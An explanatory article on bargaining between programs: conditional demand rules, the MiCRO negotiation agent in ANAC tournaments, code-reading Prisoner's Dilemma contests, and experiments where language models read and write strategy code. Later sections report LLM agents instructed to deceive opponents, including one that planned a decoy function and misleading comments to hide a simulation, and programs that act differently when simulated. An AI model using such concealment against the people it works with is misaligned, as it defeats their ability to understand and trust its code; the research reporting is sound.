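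Submitting a program that lowers its demand when it detects a clash wouldn't help Bob either, because Alice could exploit it in the way the Center's agenda describes. The two also can't rely on thinking alike, because even if they follow the same theory of rational choice, they may model the situation differently or have different evidence.

DiGiovanni concludes that bargaining theory shouldn't assume a Nash equilibrium, because each agent has a reason to avoid the information that would let it reply well to the other's actual program. The post answers three objections:

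- **Rational agents can learn what to expect from each other's past behaviour.** DiGiovanni replies that those decisions may have come from beliefs the agent has since changed, in situations with much less at stake.
- **Rational agents can predict each other by asking what they would do themselves.** DiGiovanni thinks this works only within groups of agents that reason in similar ways, and there may be several such groups.
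- **Real behaviour fits the equilibrium model.** People often depart from it, DiGiovanni answers, even in games far simpler than a contest between conditional programs.

These replies make it plausible that careful agents could clash, but include no estimate of how often. DiGiovanni claims only that a clash is possible. He wrote in 2023 that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because a wider range of opponents accept fair demands.

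A reader of the first post objected that incompatible demands needn't ruin both sides. In the reader's example, two players each want 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with *x* per cent, then

*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*),

so each keeps 47%. By the same rule, two demands for 60% would leave each player with 20%. Asking for too much also doesn't pay: against an opponent who wants 50%, a player who raises its own demand from 50% to 60% ends up with 40%. However, the opponent is left with only 30%, and the scheme works only if both sides have adopted it before they clash.

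### Fixed demands and short conditional rules

NineBot and FiveBot are rigid in the plainest sense, because their demands never change. A program can also commit itself to a short rule that makes its demand depend on a test of the opponent. Such a rule can be almost as easy to read as a fixed demand. Three examples use NineBot and FiveBot in their tests:

- **ProbeBot** runs the opponent's program against NineBot. If the opponent would ask for 1 or less, ProbeBot demands 9. Otherwise it demands 5. This adapts an example of DiGiovanni's, in which a program demands everything if it can prove that the opponent would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half.
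- **YieldBot** runs the opponent's program against FiveBot. If the opponent would demand more than 5, YieldBot takes what is left. Otherwise it demands 5.
- **GradedBot** uses the same test as YieldBot, but it gives way to a demand *d* above 5 only with probability 4.5/*d*. Otherwise it demands 5.

The table gives average payoffs, with the row program's payoff first. In the last column, the opponent's owner reads the row program and then submits the simplest program that earns the most against it.

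| | FollowBot | NineBot | FiveBot | An exact copy | Best reply after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NineBot** (fixed) | 9, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| **FiveBot** (fixed) | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **ProbeBot** (conditional) | 9, 1 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **YieldBot** (conditional) | 5, 5 | 1, 9 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **GradedBot** (conditional) | 5, 5 | 0.5, 4.5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

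In the first four columns, where the opponents are already fixed, ProbeBot does at least as well as either fixed demand. It takes 9 from FollowBot, as NineBot does, and still splits evenly with FiveBot and with its own copy. NineBot does better in the last column, where the opponent reads the program before submitting one. ProbeBot gives 5 to any opponent that stands firm against NineBot, so its reader submits a program that stands firm. NineBot demands 9 whatever the opponent does, so its reader has to settle for 1. A fixed demand is therefore stronger when the other side is sure to read it and can still adjust, while a conditional rule is safer when the other side may have already committed.

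YieldBot gets 1 unit from NineBot, where FiveBot gets nothing, but anyone who reads YieldBot can demand all 10 units and get them. The Center on Long-Term Risk and DiGiovanni warn about this exploitation. GradedBot also gets something from NineBot, but anyone who reads it still has no reason to demand more than 5. Its bargaining power comes from a rule that the opponent can't change, as it does for the small automata that can blackmail a stronger opponent.

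Two conditional rules can still clash. When ProbeBot meets YieldBot, it finds that YieldBot would give way to NineBot, so it demands 9. YieldBot finds that ProbeBot would demand only 5 from FiveBot, so it demands 5. Both get nothing, even though YieldBot's author wrote it to avoid clashes. Each program tested how the other responds to a fixed demand, but neither program's demand is fixed. Some researchers propose adding a clause that lets the programs renegotiate after such a clash.

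## Do simple negotiators hold their own against complex ones?

The programs in the demand game make one demand each, and both sides know what every unit is worth. Most real negotiations involve several issues and many offers, and neither side knows exactly what the other wants. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition tests programs under these conditions. It has run every year since 2010, according to its organisers (ANAC, 2026), and many entries use elaborate methods to work out what their opponents want. In 2022 the researcher Dave de Jonge tested a strategy that doesn't try to do this.

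### Bargaining against a clock

In the basic form of the contest, two programs have a fixed time, often three minutes, to agree on a contract. They take turns, and on each turn a program can accept the other's last offer, which ends the negotiation, or make a counteroffer. If there is no deal by the deadline, each gets its reservation value, which is what it would have had anyway and is often zero.

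A contract settles several issues at once, such as price and delivery date. In the simplest bargaining problems, which the organisers call linear domains, a program values a contract by adding up weighted scores for each issue. Suppose a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and delivery a weight of 0.3. A contract that scores 0.5 on price and the maximum of 1 on delivery is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 to the buyer. Each program knows its own weights and scores but not its opponent's.

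The simplest strategies are time-based. They aim for a value that falls as the deadline approaches, whatever the opponent does. Most successful entries have been adaptive. They predict how far the opponent will concede and hold out for that much. De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, points out that neither kind is best in general. An adaptive program does best if all its opponents are time-based, but if they are all adaptive, a time-based program that concedes little does best because they all concede to it, as FollowBot does to NineBot.

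Adaptive programs rely on opponent modelling, which means inferring an opponent's preferences or strategy from its offers. A common way to estimate preferences is to count how often each option appears. If an opponent keeps changing the price but asks for Monday delivery every time, the program infers that Monday delivery is important to the opponent.

ChargingBoul, which came second in the main league in 2022, models both its opponent's preferences and its opponent's strategy. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) explains that the agent concedes very late by default. In a 60-second negotiation, its target utility is still about 0.83 after 54 seconds, then drops to 0.5 in the last six. After each negotiation, it counts the different offers the opponent made in the first and second halves. If the second half contains more, it splits that half in two and compares again. If the later part contains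 more in five successive comparisons, the last of which compares the final 1/32 of the offers with the 1/32 before it, ChargingBoul takes this as a sign that the opponent conceded very late. It then waits about as long before conceding the next time they meet.

ChargingBoul makes no extra concessions to opponents it classifies as hardliners. Shymanski reasons that hardliners do well only by exploiting programs that give in, so over a whole tournament a failed negotiation hurts them more than it hurts ChargingBoul.

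### MiCRO, one offer at a time

De Jonge's strategy is called MiCRO, short for "minimal concession in reply to new offers". It works as follows:

1. Before the negotiation, MiCRO lists all possible offers from best to worst for itself.
2. On each turn, it counts the different offers it has made and the different offers it has received.
3. If it has made no more than it has received, it is ready to propose the next offer on its list. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random.
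4. It accepts the opponent's offer if that is at least as good as the worst offer it is currently willing to make.

MiCRO also never goes below its reservation value. It needs only a ranking of the offers, not a numerical value for each.

Suppose two MiCROs divide 10 units and there are five possible splits: 9–1, 7–3, 5–5, 3–7 and 1–9. The first number is player 1's share, so the players rank the splits in opposite order.

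| Turn | Player | Least it will accept | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Player 1 | – | proposes 9–1 |
| **2** | Player 2 | 9 | rejects 1 and proposes 1–9 |
| **3** | Player 1 | 7 | rejects 1 and proposes 7–3 |
| **4** | Player 2 | 7 | rejects 3 and proposes 3–7 |
| **5** | Player 1 | 5 | rejects 3 and proposes 5–5 |
| **6** | Player 2 | 5 | accepts 5–5 |

If player 2 instead proposed 1–9 every time, player 1's MiCRO would propose 9–1 and 7–3 and then keep repeating those two offers until the deadline. Like FiveBot, MiCRO gets nothing from an opponent that always demands 9.

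MiCRO resembles tit-for-tat, but it ignores the size of a concession. A large sacrifice by the opponent may be worth very little to MiCRO, and MiCRO has no way to measure the opponent's loss. It therefore treats every new offer as a concession, even one that is worse for MiCRO than the previous offer.

### Tests against earlier winners

De Jonge ran MiCRO against the top programs from four years of the competition. A score of 1 means a program got its favourite contract. The averages in the table include negotiations between two copies of the same program.

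| Rivals from | Best rival | MiCRO's average | Best rival's average | MiCRO against its copy | Best rival against its copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2012** | AgentLG | 0.689 | 0.66 | 0.790 | 0.64 |
| **2013** | MetaAgent | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.745 | 0.68 |
| **2018** | Beta One | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.708 |
| **2019** | Agent GG | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.753 | 0.747 |

MiCRO came first or tied for first every time, though some of the margins are small. Without the negotiations between copies of the same program, it tied with AgentLG as well as with Agent GG. The rivals from 2018 and 2019 were at a disadvantage because they were written for different tasks. The 2018 contest involved more than two parties, and the 2019 programs had to work with incomplete information about their own preferences. The 2012 and 2013 results are fairer comparisons. MetaAgent, the best rival from 2013, used a trained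 classifier to choose among programs from earlier years.

De Jonge also treated the choice of program as a game in which two owners each pick a program from the list and receive its average score as their payoff. In all four experiments, it was a Nash equilibrium for both owners to pick MiCRO. With the 2018 rivals, for example, an owner who switched from MiCRO to Beta One while the opponent kept MiCRO would get 0.686 instead of 0.745. It was also an equilibrium in that experiment for both to pick Beta One, but each owner then got only 0.708.

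The results suggested that the linear domains, which researchers still used as a standard test, were too easy to show the value of opponent modelling. De Jonge therefore did not conclude that opponent modelling is useless.

### What the proofs guarantee

When two MiCROs negotiate, they work down their lists at the same pace until some offer is acceptable to both. De Jonge calls the least each side can get at this point its balance value. In the example, this value is 5 for both players.

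De Jonge proved that MiCRO never agrees to less than its balance value if its opponent is consistent. A seller who asks for $100, turns down $75 and then asks for only $50 is inconsistent, because the seller should have tried to get $75 first. A consistent program also never rejects an offer at least as good as one it has already made.

The five splits show why this works. Before player 1's MiCRO will take less than 5, it must have proposed 5–5 and received at least three different offers. Only 1–9 and 3–7 are better for player 2 than 5–5, so at least one of player 2's offers must have been 5–5 or worse for itself. If player 2 made that offer before it saw player 1's proposal of 5–5, consistency requires it to accept. If it rejected 5–5 before making such an offer, it must propose 5–5 itself before it offers anything worse, and MiCRO will accept.

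De Jonge also proved that, for at least one of the two sides, some opponent can push MiCRO down to its balance value. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports a later proof that MiCRO is optimal among consistent strategies under conditions that usually hold in the competition.

The assumption of consistency matters a good deal, because an opponent that knows MiCRO's rule can exploit it by being inconsistent. Suppose player 2 goes first and offers 7–3, 5–5, 3–7 and 1–9 in turn, while rejecting everything MiCRO proposes. MiCRO rejects each offer because its own demand is still slightly higher, but it counts each one as a concession and lowers that demand. After the fourth offer, MiCRO proposes 3–7, and its next step is to accept 1 unit. Player 2 repeats 1–9 and gets 9. In a domain with many contracts that suit neither side, the opponent can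 offer those instead to lower MiCRO's demand. MiCRO is easy to analyse, but an opponent that has read its code can exploit it in a way that other opponents would have to discover.

### Balanced and lopsided domains

Since MiCRO counts offers, its balance value could be far from a reasonable compromise. De Jonge compared it with the Nash bargaining solution in the 35 domains from 2012 and 2013. On a scale where each side's worst contract is worth 0 and its best 1, both sides' balance values were within 0.1 of the Nash solution in 29 of the domains, and within 0.05 in 20. De Jonge saw no obvious reason for them to be so close.

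Another of de Jonge's results concerns contracts that can't be improved for one side without making them worse for the other. If both sides have the same number of contracts that they like at least as much as such a contract, its values are exactly the balance values. The even split in the example meets this condition, since each player has three contracts that they like at least as much as the split.

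A small change to the list breaks the symmetry. If the possible splits are 9–1, 8–2, 7–3, 5–5 and 1–9, the Nash solution is still 5–5, but it is fourth on player 1's list and second on player 2's. Two MiCROs meet at 7–3, the middle of both lists. On de Jonge's scale, each side is 0.25 away from the Nash solution. Adding more splits that favour player 1 can make the outcome worse for player 2. If the list contains every split from 9–1 to 8–2 in steps of 0.1, plus 5–5 and 1–9, player 2 gets only 1.6.

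A tournament can hide this weakness. If MiCRO plays both sides of the five-split domain against a copy of itself, it gets 7 once and 3 once, so it still averages 5. De Jonge's experiments and the 2022 league both had each program play both roles.

Lopsided reservation values can leave both players worse off. In the original example with five splits, if player 2 could get 6 units elsewhere, its MiCRO proposes 1–9 and 3–7 and then has no acceptable offers left. Player 1's MiCRO stops after proposing 9–1, 7–3 and 5–5, because it has received only two different offers. They never agree, though 3–7 would leave both better off than no deal. De Jonge's result about pushing MiCRO down to its balance value doesn't cover such cases, because it requires both balance values to be above the players' reservation values.

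### The 2022 league

De Jonge entered MiCRO in the 2022 league, which used new, randomly generated domains with roughly 200 to 10,000 possible contracts. Each program negotiated with every other program 50 times in a row and could store data between negotiations to learn how each opponent behaved. More than half of the entries did this, but MiCRO did not.

Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, reran the league with all 19 valid entries, for a total of 427,500 negotiations. ChargingBoul came first with an average score of 0.739, and MiCRO came tenth with 0.640. MiCRO scored lower than ChargingBoul because it reached a deal in only 71% of its negotiations, compared with 89%, and a failed negotiation scored 0. These figures imply that MiCRO averaged about 0.90 when it reached a deal, compared with 0.83 for ChargingBoul.

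The four highest-scoring programs all learned from one negotiation to the next. When Renting erased the stored data after every negotiation, one of them, DreamTeam109Agent, fell from third place to 17th. MiCRO dropped from tenth to 14th, even though its own behaviour didn't depend on stored data. Some rivals had probably been learning how to reach agreements with it.

Renting then used the scores from each pairing to look for Nash equilibria, as de Jonge had done. Two programs, MiCRO and a learning program called SuperAgent, were each the best response to their own copies. Two copies of MiCRO scored 0.820 each, and two copies of SuperAgent scored 0.767 each. Renting also found 21 equilibria in which the owners choose their programs at random, all with lower payoffs. The program that won the league was not a best response to its own copy.

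The table gives the row program's average score against each column program.

| | ChargingBoul | SuperAgent | MiCRO | ProcrastinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChargingBoul** | 0.809 | 0.684 | 0.764 | 0.490 |
| **SuperAgent** | 0.816 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.547 |
| **MiCRO** | 0.822 | 0.657 | 0.820 | 0.104 |
| **ProcrastinAgent** | 0.683 | 0.688 | 0.085 | 0.377 |

### Tenth place and an equilibrium

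MiCRO can place tenth in the league and still be an equilibrium strategy because the league average gives equal weight to each of the other 18 programs, while the equilibrium depends only on results against MiCRO. None of the other 18 programs scores more than 0.764 against MiCRO, so an owner whose opponent uses MiCRO should choose it too. MiCRO is also the best of the 19 programs to use against ChargingBoul.

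Half of the gap between MiCRO's average score in the league and ChargingBoul's comes from three opponents, ProcrastinAgent, BIUagent and SmartAgent, which finished 11th, 14th and last. Few owners would choose these programs after seeing the results. ProcrastinAgent's scores look like those of a program that hardly ever concedes. It scored 1.000 against AgentFish, the program that agreed most often, but only 0.085 against MiCRO, which stops conceding when its opponent does. MiCRO scored 0.104 in those negotiations, while ChargingBoul scored 0.490 against ProcrastinAgent.

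MiCRO also gains less than it could from opponents that concede too easily. Suppose player 2 proposes the five splits in order from 1–9 to 9–1, whatever player 1 does. A program that always asked for 9 would eventually get it, but MiCRO matches each concession with one of its own and settles for 5.

De Jonge had expected this. De Jonge's two-page report on the entry, *MiCRO Agent 2022* (2022), describes MiCRO as hard to exploit but unable to exploit weaker opponents, and warns that it might not score very high in a tournament that included them.

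The best program for an owner therefore depends on the opponents it will meet. Suppose a share *q* of opponents use MiCRO and the rest are spread evenly across all 19 programs. Using Renting's scores, MiCRO then averages 0.820*q* + 0.649(1 − *q*), while ChargingBoul averages 0.764*q* + 0.743(1 − *q*). MiCRO is the better choice only if *q* is above about 63%. The equilibrium would be stable once most owners had adopted MiCRO, but early adopters would score lower than if they had chosen ChargingBoul.

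The averages also depend heavily on which programs enter. Using the same results, Renting ranked the programs in every possible group of at least two of the 19, a total of 524,268 groups. Every program, even SmartAgent, came first in some groups. MiCRO won only about 2,000 of the roughly 262,000 groups that included it, which suggests that its low ranking was not just due to which programs had entered. These rankings all exclude negotiations between two copies of the same program, where MiCRO does especially well.

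Equilibrium is not a neutral measure either, because it assumes that owners are perfectly rational and know all the scores, and a new program could change the equilibrium. Renting considered several other ways to rank the programs and found none convincing. Elo ratings, for example, assume that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C, which may not be true of negotiating programs.

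The new domains were not an especially hard test of MiCRO's symmetry either. In about a third of them, Renting's balance values exactly matched the contract that gives the two sides the highest total. All the programs did better in balanced domains, but their ranking was nearly the same in unbalanced ones.

### Three players at the table

With more than one opponent, MiCRO needs a new rule for when to concede. If it matched the opponent that had made the most offers, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a third player conceded nothing. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues therefore made it match the opponent that had made the fewest offers.

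This caused a deadlock. Suppose player 1 repeats an old offer, player 2 accepts it, and player 3 rejects it. Nobody has made a new offer, so nobody concedes, and the same thing can happen again every round. The solution was to count accepting an offer for the first time as a concession, just like proposing one.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues tested the new version of MiCRO in groups of three against the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018, using ten domains from 2015. MiCRO averaged 0.814, just ahead of the 2018 winner, AgreeableAgent, with 0.805, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Three copies of MiCRO formed an equilibrium, scoring 0.837 each. Three copies of PonPoko, the 2017 winner, also formed an equilibrium, scoring 0.746 each.

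MiCRO did much worse in some mixed groups. When the other two players were a MiCRO and a PonPoko, a third player using MiCRO scored only 0.631, the lowest of the four options, while one using AgreeableAgent scored 0.701. A strategy that waits for the slowest opponent can lose a deal because one player concedes too little, even if all the others would concede more.

De Jonge intended MiCRO as a benchmark, not for practical use or for negotiations with people. A designer who adds opponent modelling can compare the results with MiCRO's to check whether the extra complexity improves them. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026) now rewards a program for misleading its opponent as well as for the deal it gets. MiCRO is poorly suited to this, because its new offers reveal its favourite contracts in exact order.

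## What happens when people and language models write the programs?

MiCRO's rivals had access to its offers but not its code. Other contests have given each program its opponent's code or a way to run it, and researchers have begun using language models to write and read such programs. In these settings, the people and models writing the programs make mistakes, run out of time and have to guess what everyone else will submit.

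### One round with the code in view

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for users of LessWrong. Each entrant wrote one function in Scheme, a language that makes it easy to run another program's text. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. Every program played every other once. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. The tournament drew 21 entries and offered a prize of half a bitcoin.

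The top three programs ignored the opponent's code. The winner, with 39 points, defected at random 80% of the time. The next two, with 38 and 36, cooperated half the time. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes this as evidence that attempts to analyse the code had failed badly. But each pair played only one round, so luck mattered a lot. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28. One participant later reran the tournament 100 times, which changed the order.

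| How the program played | Original score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated only with the three CooperateBots** | 33 | 37.1 |
| **Defected against everyone in the original run** | 34 | 36.2 |
| **Defected 80% of the time** | 39 | 35.0 |
| **Defected half the time** (two programs) | 38 and 36 | 32.0 and 32.5 |
| **Always cooperated** (three programs) | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |

Random play was therefore not the best approach, but frequent defection scored well because too few of the programs that examined their opponents managed to punish it. The person who wrote the program in the second row had expected plenty of mutual cooperation. That program ran its opponent and was designed to cooperate with others that did the same, but it also checked whether the opponent could reproduce code correctly. In the original run, it never cooperated.

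Simple text checks did badly. The program that finished last cooperated if the opponent's code contained "quine", the name for a program that reproduces its own text, or if it contained neither "eval" nor "thread". The first check made it cooperate with the program that defected against everyone, and the second would have made it cooperate with DefectBot.

Programs that ran their opponents didn't depend on particular words, but an opponent that chose its moves randomly could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real round. Some entries also had ordinary bugs. One crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used Scheme's command for running code, so it failed against the more sophisticated entries.

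The program with the best average cooperated with CooperateBot partly to mislead any opponent that used this as a test. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time and get 0 instead of 1. The delay improved the program's ranking but not its own score. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how to reward entrants without encouraging such behaviour.

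### A hundred rounds with simulation

A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, provided a command for simulating the opponent, so programs didn't have to analyse the opponent's text. Eleven programs played 100-round matches, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, and the weaker ones were eliminated after each stage.

The joint winners, CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot, used simulation to find out whether an opponent would punish a defection. They defected against opponents that wouldn't and mostly cooperated with those that would. In 963 of 1,000 repetitions, they tied with a third program that made a similar check.

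Simulation also helps with the last round, when a defection can no longer be punished. One participant described a short program that solves this problem. It defects if either player has ever defected. Otherwise it cooperates, except that in round 98 it simulates the rest of the match and defects if the opponent would defect in round 99 or 100. The payoffs were 5 for a lone defector and 1 each for mutual defection. An opponent that defects in round 98 gets at most 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 from the last three rounds, and one that plans to defect later gets less. Cooperating in all three rounds earns 9. Two copies of this program cooperate in all 100 rounds, without the memory limits that finite automata need to do so.

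The longest program, Pip, did poorly. Its almost 500 dense lines of code sorted opponents into many types and then searched for the best plan. It never got through the first stage, it defected against its own copy, and the organiser admitted not really understanding how it worked. A variant of tit-for-tat that used no simulation regularly got through the first stage. These are only two programs, and nobody compared length with score across the field.

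Cooperation was much more successful in 2014 than in 2013, but this doesn't prove that simulation works better than reading code. Programs could already run their opponents in 2013. The 2014 matches also had 100 rounds, which makes cooperation easier even without simulation.

### Two hundred and forty characters

Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* records a competition on the prediction market site in which entrants wrote JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Each program had one second to choose each action, and received the opponent's code, its own code, the history of the match and a command for running other programs. Each match lasted a random number of rounds between 1 and 100. In each round, both programs got 2 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected; if only one defected, it got 3 and the other got 0. A program's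 final score was the sum of its average points per round against all the programs, including itself.

Even at this length, many programs didn't work. The organiser removed 20 of the 62 entries, eight of them for syntax errors. Each of the remaining 42 would have scored 84 if all had always cooperated and 42 if all had always defected. The average score was 59.5, and only the winner scored more than 84.

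| Rule | Characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 6 | 42.3 |
| **Cooperate if the opponent's code has more than 15 characters** | 17 | 50.1 |
| **Cooperate if the opponent's code contains "r = 1"**, the command to cooperate | 32 | 55.0 |
| **Always defect** | 6 | 57.0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 43 | 66.2 |
| **Grim trigger** | 24 | 68.3 |
| **The winner** | 240 | 85.5 |

Both text checks in the table did worse than always defecting and were easy to fool. Someone submitted DefectBot with an extra command that didn't affect its choice, and this padded version scored 61.1. About half of its advantage over plain DefectBot came from the length-checking program, which cooperated with the padded version and defected against the short one.

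The winner simulated three of the opponent's moves: the current one and the two that would follow if the winner defected twice. If those moves were "cooperate, defect, defect", the opponent was cooperative but would punish defection, so the winner played tit-for-tat. In almost every other case, it defected. It therefore took advantage of CooperateBot, as PrudentBot does, but cooperated with tit-for-tat and the grim trigger.

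The winner also concealed its test. Some programs could detect when an opponent was running them with the organiser's command, so the winner contained its own version of that command. In the simulation, it gave the opponent the text of tit-for-tat instead of the winner's code. If the opponent ran this text, it would get an answer at once, which avoided an endless chain of simulations. But the opponent was then reacting to a different program from the one it really faced, so the test could have misled the winner about opponents that compare texts.

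Other programs used recognition to help a favourite. Entrants could bet on the result, and one submitted three programs that cooperated only with chosen opponents, reasoning that backing a strong program and helping it win was an easier way to profit. The winner benefited from four such helpers, though its author hadn't arranged this. According to an analysis of 100 repetitions, the top five would have finished in the same order without the helpers.

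The winner used all 240 characters, and the extra length helped because it made room for a test of how the opponent would respond to defection. But the grim trigger, at little more than half that length, beat tit-for-tat. The contest did not measure how length affected payoffs in general.

### Can language models predict what a program will do?

A language model can read code without running it or finding a formal proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well 12 models do this, using 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot.

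To check that the models weren't just recognising familiar names, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies. In a third version they replaced nearly all the names in the code with random strings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. All except o4-mini, which by default reasons before it answers, had instructions to think step by step.

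| Model | Original code | Strategy names disguised | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Scrambling the names did little harm to the better models, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. This is an advantage over CliqueBot, which one extra space can defeat. Reasoning before answering also helped a great deal, raising a small Mistral model's accuracy from 40.2% to 79.7%. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

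The test covers only part of what a negotiator needs to know. CooperateBot, tit-for-tat and the grim trigger all cooperate for ten rounds with CooperateBot, so the correct answer is the same for all three. A model could get a perfect score without being able to tell which of them punishes defection. An error rate of 12% would also be a serious problem against an opponent who searched for code that the model misreads.

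The programs ranged from 23 to 278 lines, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not compare the models' accuracy with the programs' length or complexity. The results therefore don't show whether the models understood shorter programs more easily.

### What language models write

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages. At each stage, each copy wrote a new program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the game. Before writing, a copy could study the opponent's previous program and all earlier results. Each program also received the opponent's current code when it ran.

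They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour, so cooperating means leaving those coins alone.

Each copy had one of three goals. The selfish type had to maximise its score. The cooperative type had to do the same without deceiving or harming its opponent, though it could defend itself. The deceptive type could mislead its opponent, including through how its code looked.

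All three types earned the most against the cooperative type, which the other two exploited only moderately. According to a classification of the programs by another language model, GPT-4o, cooperative agents mainly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones that regularly used feints. Despite this, they didn't do much better than their opponents.

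One deceptive agent in the Coin Game failed to carry out such a trick. It noticed that its opponent always followed a simple, predictable rule, so it planned to simulate the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It also planned to hide the simulation behind innocent names, misleading comments and a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. But the program that the model then wrote had no decoy or comments, and anyone who read it could see the simulation.

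Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tracked the programs' complexity with two standard measures. One counts the independent paths through the code, and the other estimates how much effort the code takes to understand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both measures fell from stage to stage as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, both rose, then dropped slightly at the end. The researchers did not compare either measure with the payoffs of individual programs, so it is unclear whether the simpler programs earned more.

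In both games, the programs made most use of the opponent's code in the first stage and much less later. Yet about 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program. The language model was adapting between stages, so the programs themselves no longer had to. A simple program restricts its author less if the author can keep replacing it, but other players then have to predict the author as well as the program.

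Finally, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which types would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the selfish type took over from every starting mixture. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents. The calculation covers only these three types, so a different kind of program might still invade.

In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with opponents whose code was similar to their own. Pairs of these programs, written without coordination, played ten matches of 20 rounds and cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After both had cooperated, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This looks like a less fragile CliqueBot, but the instructions also recommended starting with cooperation and using tit-for-tat when in doubt, which could produce the same result without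 any comparison of code. They also suggested trusting very short programs and being careful with long ones, although a program that always defects is among the shortest possible.

### Using a language model to find the best reply

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* starts from a problem in machine learning. Agents that learn by trial and error usually store their strategy in a neural network, and another agent can't make sense of the millions of numbers inside it. The paper therefore has agents express their strategies as ordinary source code and uses a language model as an approximate interpreter. The method works like this:

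1. Hold the opponent's program fixed and give its code to the language model.
2. The model works out what the program is likely to do and writes a reply.
3. The two programs play, and automatic tests check that the reply runs without errors.
4. The model receives the payoffs and any errors as written feedback, and revises its program.
5. The other player goes through the same process against the new program.

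The model responds to what the code appears to mean, so it can treat two versions of the same rule alike. But unlike FairBot, which acts only on proofs, it can be wrong. Playing the game catches some of these mistakes, but only in situations that come up.

The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents forage together on a grid. Adapting to the other player usually benefits both in such tasks, but it could be a weakness in the demand game, because the method would give way to NineBot, as FollowBot does.

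### Strategies in plain English

Glass replaces programs with short texts in ordinary English, each describing a strategy for the Open-Strategy Dictator Game. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the recipient, who has no say, or takes them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' texts and decides what the dictator's strategy implies for this particular recipient. Nine strategies played both roles against each other and against themselves, which required 81 decisions.

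Glass assumes that extra units matter less the more a player has, and values *v* units at ln(1 + *v*). Taking everything is worth 4.11 to the dictator, and an equal split is worth 3.43 to each player. The dictator loses only 0.68 by sharing, so receiving an equal share once makes up for giving one about five times. The table lists the top three strategies and the bottom two.

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
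|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share if the recipient would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperative strategies, but not overly generous ones | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

The dictators shared in 55 of the 81 decisions. This figure doesn't show that transparency caused the sharing, because Glass ran no version in which the strategies were hidden, and the total depends on which nine strategies took part. The tournament does show how a strategy can lose out by being selfish when others can read it. Only Generous shared with Selfish, because the other dictators could read what Selfish would do in their place.

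The result also depends on the payoffs. If each unit were worth the same however many a player had, sharing would move 30 units from one player to the other without creating any gain. Glass finds that cooperation collapses if an equal split is worth less than half as much to each player as taking everything.

Readable, well-intended strategies can still punish each other. Cooperation coalition punishes Generous for rewarding selfish players. Chivalry protects Generous, so it punishes Cooperation coalition, which punishes Chivalry in return. In Glass's model of strong competition between strategies, about 80% of starting populations ended with Cooperation coalition among the survivors and Generous nearly extinct. In the rest, Chivalry and Generous survived.

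The language model influences the outcome more than a neutral reader would. When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their rules. Löb's theorem settles the choice for two FairBots, but nothing in Mirror's text settles it for two Mirrors. The model chose sharing, partly because it associated the rule with tit-for-tat. Mirror's success therefore depends on a reader that chooses cooperation when the rules allow either.

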